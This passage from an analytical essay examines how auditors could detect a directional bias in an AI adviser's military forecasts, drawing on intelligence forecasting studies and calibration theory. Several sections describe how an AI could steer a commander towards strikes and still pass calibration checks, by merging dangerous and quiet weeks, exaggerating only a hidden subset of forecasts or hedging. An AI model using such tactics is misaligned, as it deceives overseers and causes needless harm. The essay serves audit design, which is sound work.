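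The unit supplied about 220 usable outcomes a year. At that rate, if a developer replaced an AI adviser's model every six months, there would be about 110 outcomes for each version, enough to detect a bias of 6.5 points.

A coarse scale also makes a small bias harder to notice. The Canadian analysts could not state 13%, because their scale had no value between 10% and 25%. An analyst with the running example's bias would say 25% in one of every five cases where 10% was right, and each of those forecasts would look like an ordinary difference of judgement.

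### What an auditor has to leave out

Fewer than two fifths of the judgments in the Canadian reports ended up in the analysis.

| Stage | Judgments left |
| --- | --- |
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numeric probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the final analysis | 1,514 |

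About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". About 20% of the numeric forecasts had an ambiguous outcome, usually because the forecast was too vague and the evidence pointed both ways. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out both groups had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The Brier score rose but was still good in both checks. It rose to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial scores and, separately, to 0.097 when they treated every forecast without a number as 50%.

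This is reassuring about accuracy but much less so about directional bias. If the analysts had overstated the chance by 15 points in the 381 ambiguous cases and had no bias elsewhere, their average bias over all the numeric forecasts would have been about three points, but the cases with clear outcomes would have shown none. Excluding ambiguous cases would also make an AI look less biased if it worded its most slanted forecasts vaguely, whether or not it did so on purpose.

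The outcomes also contain some error. The two experts both coded 50 of the forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. As with the questions that AI agents resolved, such errors distort a test for directional bias mainly if they are mostly in one direction.

### Were the questions easy?

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied that the Canadian analysts might have done well because their questions were easy. Tetlock's earlier research had found political experts overconfident, but those experts often forecast five years or more ahead. In the Canadian set, 59% of the forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. On more than half of the forecasts, the analysts' Brier score was 0 or 0.01, so they were nearly certain and right. Experts rated each question's difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could make an outcome look obvious.

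Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the question of whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer. A forecaster who gave a high probability may be right that a clash almost happened. An auditor can't always accept that defence, because it would excuse any exaggeration, but can't refute it in a single case.

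Easy questions make a record look more informative than it is. They reduce the typical error, and with it the minimum detectable bias, mostly by adding cases in which the answer was never in doubt. An AI is less likely to change a commander's mind in those cases.

Mandel and Barnes extended their work in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which covers 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. The forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident. Two of the paper's findings are fair evidence against the simplest version of the objection that easy questions explain this result. Forecasts highlighted in the reports as key judgments were as good as the rest, and near-certain forecasts separated events from non-events less well than more cautious ones. Neither finding shows how the analysts would do on questions several years ahead.

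The analysts in this set expressed their forecasts in words, which the researchers translated into numbers. They could translate only 2,013 forecasts because the other 1,609, or 44%, were too vague. With errors of the same size as in the first study, 2,013 outcomes could reveal an average bias of about 1.5 points, only slightly smaller than the 1.7 points from 1,514 outcomes. The translation also introduces error. If the researchers read "unlikely" as 25% when the analysts meant 22%, the translation adds three points of bias to every such forecast.

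### Forecasts in words

Intelligence analysts still normally express uncertainty in words, and the vagueness of those words has misled commanders as well as auditors. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

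In the same paper, Friedman and colleagues measure how much such vagueness reduces accuracy, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each numeric forecast to the middle of a verbal category and compared Brier scores before and after rounding. Rounding to three categories made the average score 12% worse, and rounding to two made it 31% worse. Rounding to the seven unequal categories that US intelligence guidelines recommended in 2015 made it only 0.7% worse. The losses were many times larger for the best forecasters.

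Seven categories may therefore be enough to preserve most forecasters' accuracy, but they can reverse the apparent direction of a small bias. Suppose an AI estimates a 13% chance of an event when the true chance is 10%, and its report replaces the number with a word for one of seven equal ranges. The word for the lowest range covers 0 to about 14%. An auditor who reads it as the middle of that range, about 7%, would conclude that the AI understates the chance by three points, when it actually overstates it by three.

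Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, review about ten years of the Canadian research and report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. They also find that accuracy suffers substantially when readers interpret verbal probability terms in their own way. An AI can easily supply a number with every forecast, which removes this obstacle if the headquarters keeps the numbers.

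### The dispute over the US prediction market

US intelligence agencies have run an internal prediction market in which analysts trade with points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market with 41 classified reports from 2012 to 2014. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 questions, such as whether a clash between two armed groups would kill at least 100 people by a given date. The reports contained few numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. On average, these estimates were 41.6 percentage points away from the outcome, compared with 30.2 for the market.

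Both sets of forecasts overstated how often events would happen. The study groups the forecasts into five ranges, so the averages here are estimated from the midpoints. The readings of the reports averaged about 43% and the market's forecasts about 35%, but only 18% of the events occurred, which gives biases of roughly 25 and 17 points. Both are well beyond what luck would explain, since 99 outcomes are enough to reliably detect a bias of about 10 points.

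It is less clear whose bias the first figure measures. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, notes that the five readers gave their own forecasts before they read each report. These personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market (a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188), but the readings were worse, at 0.252. A reader's personal forecasts correlated with their readings at 0.52, and both tended to overpredict. Mandel concludes that the readings largely reflect the readers' own views.

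The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since two forecasts of the same events will agree to some extent even if the reader copies the report faithfully. The readings were still imprecise, because estimates differed by at least 50 points on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. An auditor of these reports could not tell whether the 25-point bias came from the authors or the readers. The market's 17-point bias does not have this problem because the traders stated their own numbers.

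### Overconfident officials

The largest set of judgments by security officials shows overconfidence, the opposite of the Canadian analysts' error. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgments. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score of 0.280 was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

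Most of the questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were at least as overconfident on the questions about the future. They answered quickly, as part of a course, so the survey measures their intuition. The Canadian study measures forecasts that managers, and often other experts, had already reviewed.

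Friedman also found that the officials were biased toward whichever statement they were asked to judge. Half of them judged a statement, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged its opposite. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, so the officials overstated the probability of each statement by about five points on average. An AI that learns from text by such officials, or that answers questions from staff who ask only about attack, could acquire or encourage the same bias.

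The outcomes here provide much less evidence than the number of judgments suggests, because the survey had only a little over 250 separate questions and all answers to the same question were checked against the same correct answer. The Good Judgment Project data have the same structure, so Friedman and colleagues treat their 888,328 forecasts as 380 observations. The table shows the smallest average bias that the outcomes in each record could reveal, calculated from the record's typical error and assuming that the separate questions are independent.

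| Record | Kind of question | Separate outcomes | Minimum detectable bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandel and Barnes | Middle East and Africa, mostly within a year | 1,514 | 1.7 points |
| Friedman and colleagues | World politics, mostly within months | 380 | 5 |
| Friedman | Mostly current facts | About 250 | 8 |
| Stastny and Lehner | Events drawn from US intelligence reports | 99 | 10 |

Only the Canadian record could reveal a bias of three points, and it took a government unit almost seven years to build.

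### Many questions about one crisis

An AI could answer far more questions than 15 analysts, but questions about the same crisis tend to have related answers. If a government unexpectedly falls, forecasts about its army, borders and allies may all be wrong for the same reason, so counting them as independent outcomes would overstate the evidence.

Suppose the auditor has m questions about each crisis, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Luck then makes the total number of events vary more than it would for independent outcomes. The variance grows by a factor of

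1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the number of outcomes needed grows by the same factor. With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 720 outcomes of the running example become about 2,660, from 266 separate crises.

| Questions per crisis | Factor at a correlation of 0.3 | Outcomes needed | Crises needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 720 | 720 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1,580 | 317 |
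| 10 | 3.7 | 2,660 | 266 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 11,300 | 226 |

Beyond about ten questions per crisis, extra questions add little information. At this correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of questions about one crisis is only as informative as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent outcomes. The auditor therefore needs at least 216 crises, however many questions the AI answers about each.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure will vary. It can be negative, for example when one question is whether one side will win and another is whether its rival will. If the correlation were 0.3 in the Canadian record, with ten forecasts per crisis, the effective number of outcomes would be about 410 instead of 1,514, and the minimum detectable bias would rise from 1.7 to 3.3 points. If an auditor ignored the correlation, a test designed to flag 5% of calibrated forecasters would flag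 about 20% of them.

Correlated errors reduce the evidence most when the forecasts are open at the same time. If the AI makes a forecast each Monday and learns the outcome by Sunday, it can use that outcome in the next forecast. A calibrated forecaster's errors in successive weeks are then uncorrelated, even within a single war. A headquarters therefore gets more evidence from ten one-week forecasts in a row than from ten forecasts made on the same day about the next ten weeks.

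### Options the commander did not choose

Commanders need to know what will happen if they strike and if they wait, but they can do only one, so the forecast for the other never resolves. In the Canadian reports, 15% of all judgments were conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". The analysts did not assign numerical probabilities to these judgments, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of their analysis.

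This removes the outcomes the auditor most wants. In the running example, the commander strikes first whenever the AI puts the chance of attack above 12%. The AI's 13% is the chance that the enemy attacks if the commander waits, but the commander strikes, so nobody finds out whether the enemy would have attacked. The same is true in every week when the bias changes the decision. The auditor can still detect the bias if the AI also adds three points to lower forecasts, because the commander waits in those weeks.

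*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* argues that forecasts for public agencies should predict the outcome under each available option. Commanders need this information, but forecasting this way slows an audit because only the chosen option's outcome can be observed. With two options, at most half of the forecasts resolve, so the AI must make at least 1,440 for the auditor to collect 720 outcomes. With four options, it must make at least 2,880.

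Choosing between options can also make an unbiased AI look biased. Suppose two plans each carry a 10% risk of heavy losses, and a noisy AI forecasts either 7% or 13% for each at random. The commander picks the plan with the lower forecast. At least one forecast is 7% in three cases out of four, so the average forecast for the chosen plans is 8.5%. Heavy losses follow 10% of the time, so the AI appears to understate the risk by 1.5 points, although its errors across all the plans average zero.

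### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an AI correctly puts the chance of an attack at 13% a week if the commander does nothing. In half the weeks, the commander sends reinforcements, which cut the chance to 7%. Attacks then occur in 10% of weeks, so this calibrated AI has the same record as the biased one in the running example.

A biased forecast can also look calibrated. If the true chance of attack is 10% and the AI forecasts 13%, the commander may mobilise, which may alarm the enemy enough to raise the chance to 13%. More outcomes don't help in either case, because they only measure the chance of attack after the commander responds.

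The auditor can reduce the problem by recording what the commander did after each forecast and comparing only weeks with the same response. Weeks without reinforcements test the forecast fairly if the commander relied only on the AI's figure, but if the commander also had other intelligence, those weeks were probably safer to begin with. The AI could instead forecast what will happen given the response it expects, though any error could then be explained as a misjudgment of the commander.

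Not every use of a warning has this effect. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) that governments and the United Nations use conflict forecasts to try to prevent violence or, more realistically, to limit its consequences. Moving food and medicine towards an expected war zone probably changes the chance of war very little, so the outcome is still a fair test of the forecast.

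### Forecasts that resolve in large numbers

Automated systems produce some kinds of conflict forecast in bulk. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, makes new forecasts every month for each of the following 36 months. The forecasts include the expected number of deaths and the probability that violence will reach a given level, for whole countries and for squares of 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East. With about 190 countries, one-month forecasts alone would supply almost 2,300 outcomes a year for countries and more than 100,000 for squares.

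Researchers already audit such forecasts. Hegre (2020) evaluated those the system published between July 2018 and December 2019 and found that it performed well compared with earlier tests on 2015–17.

With enough outcomes, an auditor can test forecasts of even rare events. Suppose peaceful countries have a 0.5% chance of war breaking out in any month, and a system forecasts 1%. By the sample-size formula, the auditor needs about 2,000 outcomes to detect the error. Monthly forecasts for all the world's peaceful countries would produce that many in about a year, while forecasts for a single border would take 166 years.

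However, Hegre and colleagues report no deaths in 87% of their monthly observations for countries and 99% of those for the squares. The violent months come in long runs from the same wars. In the challenge they organised, teams had to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025 using data that ended in April 2024. If a war ended early in that period, all the later forecasts for that country would be wrong. At a correlation of 0.5 between months, the twelve outcomes for one country carry about as much information as two independent ones. The organisers considered one year too little for a stable evaluation and also asked for forecasts of the six years from 2018 to 2023.

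Routine tactical predictions also produce outcomes quickly. If an AI forecasts whether each of 20 supply convoys a day will come under fire, it collects 720 outcomes in 36 days. If outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, it would need about 70 days to collect as much information as 720 independent outcomes provide. An auditor could test such a system several times a year, and could test each new version before commanders had relied on it for long.

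### From frequent questions to rare ones

An unbiased record on convoys is useful evidence about an AI's forecasts of war only if the AI would make the same kind of error in both. This is plausible if the error comes from something general, such as training that makes the AI overestimate every danger, but much less plausible if it comes from what the AI has read about one particular enemy.

A conflict forecasting system can predict continuing war and continuing peace very well without being able to predict a change from one to the other. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) argues that the most reliable forecasts often come from simple models that rely on recent events, and in February 2025 a benchmark model led the rankings in the challenge, according to PRIO (2025). But Hegre and colleagues note that some of the simple entries cannot, by construction, predict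 a conflict unlike those in a country's past. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) describes the same limit in a standard statistical method, which can forecast only changes that have already occurred in its data. If a country has never gone from peace to war in the data, such a method gives war a probability of zero, and its record for that country will show no error until a war begins.

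The usual measures of success can also hide a bias. PRIO (2025) says its system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. This tests discrimination, and the result would have been the same if the system had halved every death toll it forecast. PRIO says the forecasts do tend to err on the conservative side.

Calibration can also differ between routine and important questions within one organisation. In the Canadian unit, forecasts were typically underconfident by 7.1 points when experts considered them more important for policy, and by 4.4 points otherwise. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become more cautious when more is at stake. An AI trained to be careful about serious matters might do the same, or it might overestimate the chance of bad outcomes.

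The auditor can roughly estimate how likely an AI with a clean record on some kinds of question is to be biased on a new kind. Suppose the AI's biases on different kinds of question average zero and follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is one point, the chance that the AI overstates a new kind of danger by more than three points is only about 0.1%. If the standard deviation is three points, the chance is 16%, and if it is five points, 27%. To estimate the standard deviation, the auditor needs a good record on many kinds of question, because even a million outcomes on convoys would only show the AI's bias on convoys.

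These figures assume that the AI does not deliberately save its bias for the rare questions. Under that assumption, even a short record on those questions helps. Suppose bias varies between kinds of question with a standard deviation of three points. If the forecasts then showed no average error over 60 independent outcomes of the rare kind, the chance of a bias above three points would fall from 16% to about 9%.

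## Biases that a calibration test cannot see

A strategic forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still push a commander towards one action. It can give the same forecast for weeks with different risks, so that the stated probability is right on average but hides which weeks are dangerous. A calibration test cannot detect this at any sample size. The forecaster can also exaggerate only a few of its forecasts, and the accurate ones then mask the bias in a test of the whole record. Detecting a bias in 5% of the forecasts takes 400 times as many outcomes as detecting the same bias in all of them.

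### Merging different risks into one forecast

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, model a forecaster that cares which action its user takes. In each period, the forecaster knows the true chance of an event and states a probability. The user knows nothing about the process and can only compare each probability the forecaster has used with how often the event followed. If the average gap is within a margin that shrinks as the record grows, the user treats the next forecast as the true chance and chooses the best action for it. If the gap is larger, the user ignores the forecast and the forecaster is penalized. Jain and Perchet set the penalty high enough that the forecaster never benefits from failing the test regularly.

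Their example is a place where the weather stays the same from one day to the next with a probability of 80%. The true chance of rain is therefore 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Three forecasters predict the same ten days:

| Forecaster | Forecasts used | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Calibration test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 80% and 20% | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | Passes |
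| Merging | 60% and 40% | 3 days of 5 | 2 days of 5 | Passes |
| Extreme | 100% and 0% | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | Fails |

The second forecaster has the same information as the first but reports less of it. In the long run, its 60% forecasts cover two days with an 80% chance of rain for every day with a 20% chance, which average to 60%.

Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can depart from the true probabilities only by merging them, in any proportions, and stating their average. It cannot make its forecasts more extreme than the truth, which is why the third forecaster fails.

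Jain and Perchet's main theorem shows that the best long-run payoff a forecaster can get in this way equals what it could get in a "persuasion problem", a standard economic model in which an informed party publicly commits to a rule for turning what it knows into messages. The forecaster in their model makes no such commitment, but the calibration test has the same effect. Because of the test, the user can trust that "60%" means 60%, and the forecaster can then choose which days to put under that label.

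A forecaster can also have motives other than influencing a particular decision. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows whether the chance of a rising market is 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, and precise ones improve the platform's reputation. For some values of these benefits, the platform does best by forecasting 15% and 85%, and both forecasts are calibrated.

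The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the true chances exactly, the process is stable, and the user's actions do not affect events. A real AI would know less, and a commander's actions do affect the enemy. But the basic point doesn't depend on these assumptions, because the average of several correct probabilities is always calibrated for the group as a whole.

### A calibrated forecast that doubles the strikes

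Suppose the true chance of an enemy attack is 10% in half of all weeks and 30% in the other half, and a commander strikes whenever an AI's forecast is at least 20%. If the AI reports the true chances, the commander strikes in half of the weeks. If it always forecasts 20%, the commander strikes every week, yet the forecasts are perfectly calibrated because the average chance of an attack is 20%.

The constant forecast raises the expected loss by the commander's own standard. A threshold of 20% corresponds to a loss of 0.2 for a needless strike and 0.8 for a missed attack. With truthful forecasts, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 in the quieter weeks, when the commander waits, and 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 in the more dangerous weeks, when the commander strikes. The average is 0.11, compared with 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 under the constant forecast.

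The commander can't do better by using the constant forecast differently, because waiting every week also results in a loss of 0.16. Jain and Perchet prove the general result that, in the long run, a user who takes calibrated forecasts at face value does at least as well as with any other fixed response to the same forecasts. The harm comes from information that the forecasts leave out. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) and similar work measure calibration error by what a decision-maker loses through trusting the forecasts, and that paper defines this loss for a single fixed decision. By that measure, the constant forecast has an error of zero.

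The commander's threshold limits how much the AI can merge. At a threshold of 25%, for example, the AI can forecast 25% in all the 30% weeks and a third of the 10% weeks.

| Commander strikes at | Strikes with truthful forecasts | Most strikes with calibrated forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% of weeks | 100% |
| 22% | 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | None | None |

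A calibration test therefore protects a cautious commander. It protects least when the average risk is already close to the threshold, because merging a quiet week with only a few dangerous ones is then enough to justify a strike in the quiet week.

A proper scoring rule penalises the constant forecast for its lack of discrimination. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among occasions with the same forecast. They conclude that experts should be tested on their Brier score, not on calibration alone. Both AIs here have an expected calibration score of zero, but the refinement score is 0.15 for the truthful one and 0.16 for the one that always forecasts 20%.

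A score of 0.16 isn't suspicious by itself, because an honest forecaster would get the same score if the true chance were 20% every week. The auditor needs to compare each week's score with that of a truthful reference forecast. The average difference is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.077, so by the formula for paired scores, detecting the bias requires about 370 outcomes, or seven years of weekly forecasts.

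Rewarding the AI for its score may not remove its incentive to merge. Merging worsens its Brier score by 0.01 a week and brings an extra strike every second week. Truthfulness is the better choice only if the AI values a full point of Brier score, the difference between a perfect forecast and a completely wrong one, at least 50 times as much as one extra strike.

The commander can't simply rely on experience either. Jain and Perchet also consider a user who ignores calibration and learns which action has worked best after each forecast. The forecaster can do at least as well against such a user, and sometimes better. In one example, the forecaster swaps the meanings of its two forecasts halfway through and raises its average payoff from 2 to about 2.5, because the user takes a while to adjust. An auditor who checks the record after every outcome would have a good chance of catching such a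 swap, since each forecast would stop matching the frequency of events, but a steady merger would not produce this mismatch.

### Passing with no knowledge at all

An AI can also pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the enemy. If attacks have always come in about 20% of weeks, an AI that forecasts 20% every week will be calibrated for as long as that rate holds. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster doesn't even need a stable rate. If it may randomise, it can make its forecasts match the observed frequencies as closely as it likes in the long run, whatever sequence of events occurs.

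The forecaster must randomise. If it followed a predictable rule, an opponent could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and every forecast would be wrong. Randomising prevents this because the opponent can't foresee the exact forecast.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain the result as "backcasting". The forecaster chooses its numbers so that new errors tend to offset earlier ones, which improves its track record whatever happens next, without really predicting anything. Foster and Hart still think calibration is worth having, because it lets a decision-maker use a forecast without studying the forecaster's history. Their example is a traveller who lands in a new city and can use the stated chance of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

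The result shows that calibration is no evidence of expertise. That is a limited concern for an auditor of directional bias, because a forecaster that passes by hedging still states probabilities that match the frequencies. The result does make motives harder to judge. An AI that always forecasts 20% may be hiding what it knows, or it may be unable to tell the dangerous weeks from the quiet ones. The commander strikes every week in either case, so the outcomes are the same. Knowledge matters at a higher threshold, such as 25%, where an uninformed AI that forecasts 20% never triggers a strike, but an informed one can trigger strikes in two thirds of weeks.

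Under some calibration measures, forecasters can score better by being untruthful. An honest forecaster's total error grows by chance, roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examines measures under which a forecaster can keep its total error far smaller by departing from the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) reports such a gap for U-calibration, a measure designed to protect users whatever their goals. The lowest achievable error under U-calibration does not grow with the number of forecasts.

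A forecaster that sees each outcome before making its next forecast can sometimes improve its score by misreporting its probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a measure for which true probabilities give the best expected score if the forecaster submits all its forecasts before any outcome is known. An auditor could meet that condition by collecting all the AI's forecasts for the coming month at once. The measure still can't make an AI truthful if the AI cares more about the commander's decision than about its score.

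### Heavier penalties for miscalibration

Raising the penalty for miscalibration can help the forecaster. Guo and Shmaya (2021, *Costly miscalibration*) study a platform that recommends products and incurs a penalty proportional to the gap between its claims and the truth. When the penalty is zero, customers have no reason to believe the platform. As the penalty rises, the platform's claims become more credible. Once the penalty is high enough, the platform can do as well as if it could commit to a rule in advance, which is the same limit that Jain and Perchet found.

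In one of their examples, a quarter of products are good, and a customer will buy a product that has at least a 50% chance of being good. With full information, the customer would buy a quarter of the time. But the platform can group all the good products with an equal number of bad ones and truthfully say that each has a 50% chance of being good. If the platform gains 1 from each sale and loses 1 for each unit of miscalibration, the customer buys after half of these recommendations, which is still a quarter of the time. If the penalty is 2 or more, the customer can trust the figure completely and buys after every such recommendation, so sales double. The customer gains nothing on average, because half of the purchases are bad.

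In earlier economic models, by contrast, high costs of lying lead to full disclosure. Guo and Shmaya attribute the difference to what the platform is allowed to say. In the earlier models, it must call a product good or bad, so it can avoid lying only by revealing everything. If it can state a probability, it can withhold information without saying anything false.

A calibration test is good at detecting open exaggeration, and a penalty gives the forecaster a reason to correct it. Guo and Shmaya found an example in their audit of the property site Redfin, which labelled houses "hot homes" if it gave them at least a 70% chance of receiving an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 such homes they followed in Cook County, Illinois, only 53.1% received one in that time (p < 0.0001). Detecting a gap of 17 points takes only about 50 independent outcomes. The effective sample size was probably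 well below 2,150, because all the homes came from one local market in the same two weeks, but it would have to be very small to put the conclusion in doubt.

### Tests that resist manipulation

After Foster and Vohra's result, theorists looked for a test that an ignorant forecaster could not pass. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing". For a single forecaster that predicts one period at a time, Shmaya (2008) proved in *Many inspections are manipulable* that if a test almost always passes a forecaster who knows the truth, an ignorant one can pass it almost as reliably. The proof covers all "Borel" tests, a class that includes any test an auditor could carry out.

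*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) avoids this result by requiring the expert to announce a complete theory before the first outcome, including what they would forecast after every possible sequence of events. The auditor can then use forecasts for histories that never happened, which a record of weekly forecasts does not contain. No human analyst could write such a theory for a war. A developer could come closer by giving the auditor a frozen copy of the AI, although the inputs to its forecasts, such as intelligence reports, are much harder to list in advance than sequences of rainy and dry days.

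Comparing forecasters is more practical. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a "cross-calibration" test, which checks how often events occur for each combination of the experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30% for the same periods. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one expert must eventually fail. The paper proves that an expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, whatever the others do, and that an ignorant one fails in all but a small set of possible worlds.

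The test also detects merging, and does so faster than a comparison of scores. In the example with true risks of 10% and 30%, the auditor sorts the weeks into two groups by the truthful reference forecast. Attacks come in 10% of the weeks in one group and 30% in the other, but the AI said 20% for both. Detecting these ten-point gaps, which run in opposite directions, takes about 97 outcomes, compared with 370 for the paired Brier scores. As in the running example, the test needs fewer outcomes because it checks whether the AI's figure is right instead of whether the two forecasters are equally accurate.

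The reference forecast's probabilities don't have to be accurate either, as long as it separates higher-risk weeks from lower-risk ones. If it puts a week in the correct group only three times out of four, attacks occur in 15% of the weeks in one group and 25% in the other. The gap from the AI's 20% forecast falls to five points, and the auditor needs about 390 outcomes. A single observable fact, such as whether enemy units have left their barracks, could replace the reference forecast, provided it is related to the risk of attack.

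Another comparative test, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and favours the one with the larger product. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises the guarantee that if one forecaster knows the truth and the other does not, either the test identifies the informed one or the two forecasters' predictions are close. In the example here, the evidence for the truthful forecaster would reach 20 to 1 after about 92 weeks on average.

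Both tests depend on who the other forecaster is. According to Feinberg and Stewart, ignorant experts who coordinate their forecasts can act as one and pass. Two AI systems may do the same without coordinating if their shared training data biases them in the same direction. Feinberg and Stewart also offer a stricter test. If the experts choose their forecasts independently, at most one ignorant expert can normally pass it, but it also fails some experts who know the truth. Although their test exposes a false expert in a finite time, they can't give a general limit on how long that takes.

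### A few biased forecasts among many

Merging leaves every forecast correct on average. A directional bias in only some forecasts does leave a gap between stated and true probabilities, but the accurate forecasts dilute it. If the AI states 13% for a true chance of 10% in one forecast out of 20 and is accurate in the other 19, its average bias is 0.15 percentage points. The number of outcomes needed is proportional to the inverse square of the average bias, so if outcomes vary by chance about as much as before, the auditor needs 20² × 720, or about 288,000.

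If the auditor tests only the biased forecasts, 720 are enough, and the AI produces that many in 14,400 forecasts. In general, if a share f of the forecasts is biased, a pooled test needs 720/f² outcomes, while a test of only the biased subset needs 720/f forecasts in total.

| Share of forecasts with the bias | Pooled test | Test of the right subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 720 | 720 |
| 50% | 2,880 | 1,440 |
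| 20% | 18,000 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 288,000 | 14,400 |
| 1% | 7.2 million | 72,000 |

The Canadian intelligence unit's 220 usable outcomes a year would reach 14,400 in about 65 years and 288,000 in about 1,300.

A longer record reduces the share of forecasts that can be biased without detection, but not their number. A pooled test of n forecasts reaches 80% power when the biased share is √(720/n). Multiplying this by n gives the number of biased forecasts at that point:

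n × √(720/n) = √(720n)

With 10,000 forecasts, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the bias when about 2,700 of them (27%) are exaggerated. With 40,000 forecasts, that number is about 5,400 (13%). Four times as many forecasts can therefore contain twice as many exaggerations before the test reaches the same chance of detection. The total bias at that point also doubles, as does the variation from luck. An auditor who reports that an AI's average error is below a tenth of a percentage point has shown that biased forecasts are a small part of its work, but a commander may care more about how many needless strikes those forecasts caused.

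### When the favoured action is unknown

The auditor may not know what the AI favours, such as a strike, a withdrawal, a particular ally's plan or a supplier's equipment. Each possibility needs its own rule for which errors count as positive. The auditor can write down 20 rules before the outcomes arrive and apply them all to the same record.

Testing 20 rules needs the same correction as testing 20 kinds of forecast. In the running example, this roughly doubles the number of outcomes needed, to about 1,600. Each further rule adds little, because results on a bell curve quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. A thousand rules need only about 2,700 outcomes.

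The main risk is that none of the rules fits. If the closest rule gives the right sign to three quarters of the biased forecasts and the wrong sign to the rest, half of the bias cancels out, and the auditor needs about four times as many outcomes to detect the bias.

The same correction lets the auditor search for a hidden subset. Suppose the auditor divides the forecasts into 20 equal groups by subject, and the AI is biased in one of them. At 1,600 outcomes per group, the search takes about 32,000 forecasts. That is more than twice the 14,400 needed if the auditor knew which group was biased, but a ninth of the number required for the pooled test.

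Checking groups of forecasts for bias works only if the auditor has listed the groups beforehand. A record of 100 forecasts has about 10³⁰ subsets, and some of them will show a large bias by chance even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

### Testing where the decision changes

The auditor can use the commander's choices to decide which groups to list. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced "decision calibration", which requires that a decision-maker can work out a decision rule's true expected loss from the forecasts alone. Tang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, describe it as requiring forecasts to be unbiased for each action they lead to. If the commander strikes when the forecast is above 12%, the auditor puts the forecasts above 12% in one group and the rest in another, and compares the average forecast with the frequency of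 attacks in each.

Testing forecasts above and below a threshold separately can detect errors that cancel when the forecasts are pooled. If an AI overstates the risk by three points in half of its forecasts, all above 12%, and understates it by three points in the other half, all below 12%, its average error is zero. A pooled test can't detect this bias, however many outcomes it includes. A separate test of the upper group will detect it, and if most forecasts in that group are near 13%, it will need roughly the usual number of outcomes for a three-point bias.

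With a uniform three-point bias, the forecasts that wrongly trigger a strike all lie between 12% and 15%. Testing only that band also reduces dilution, because it leaves out thousands of forecasts about events that were almost certain or almost impossible. The band has to be wider if the bias could be larger.

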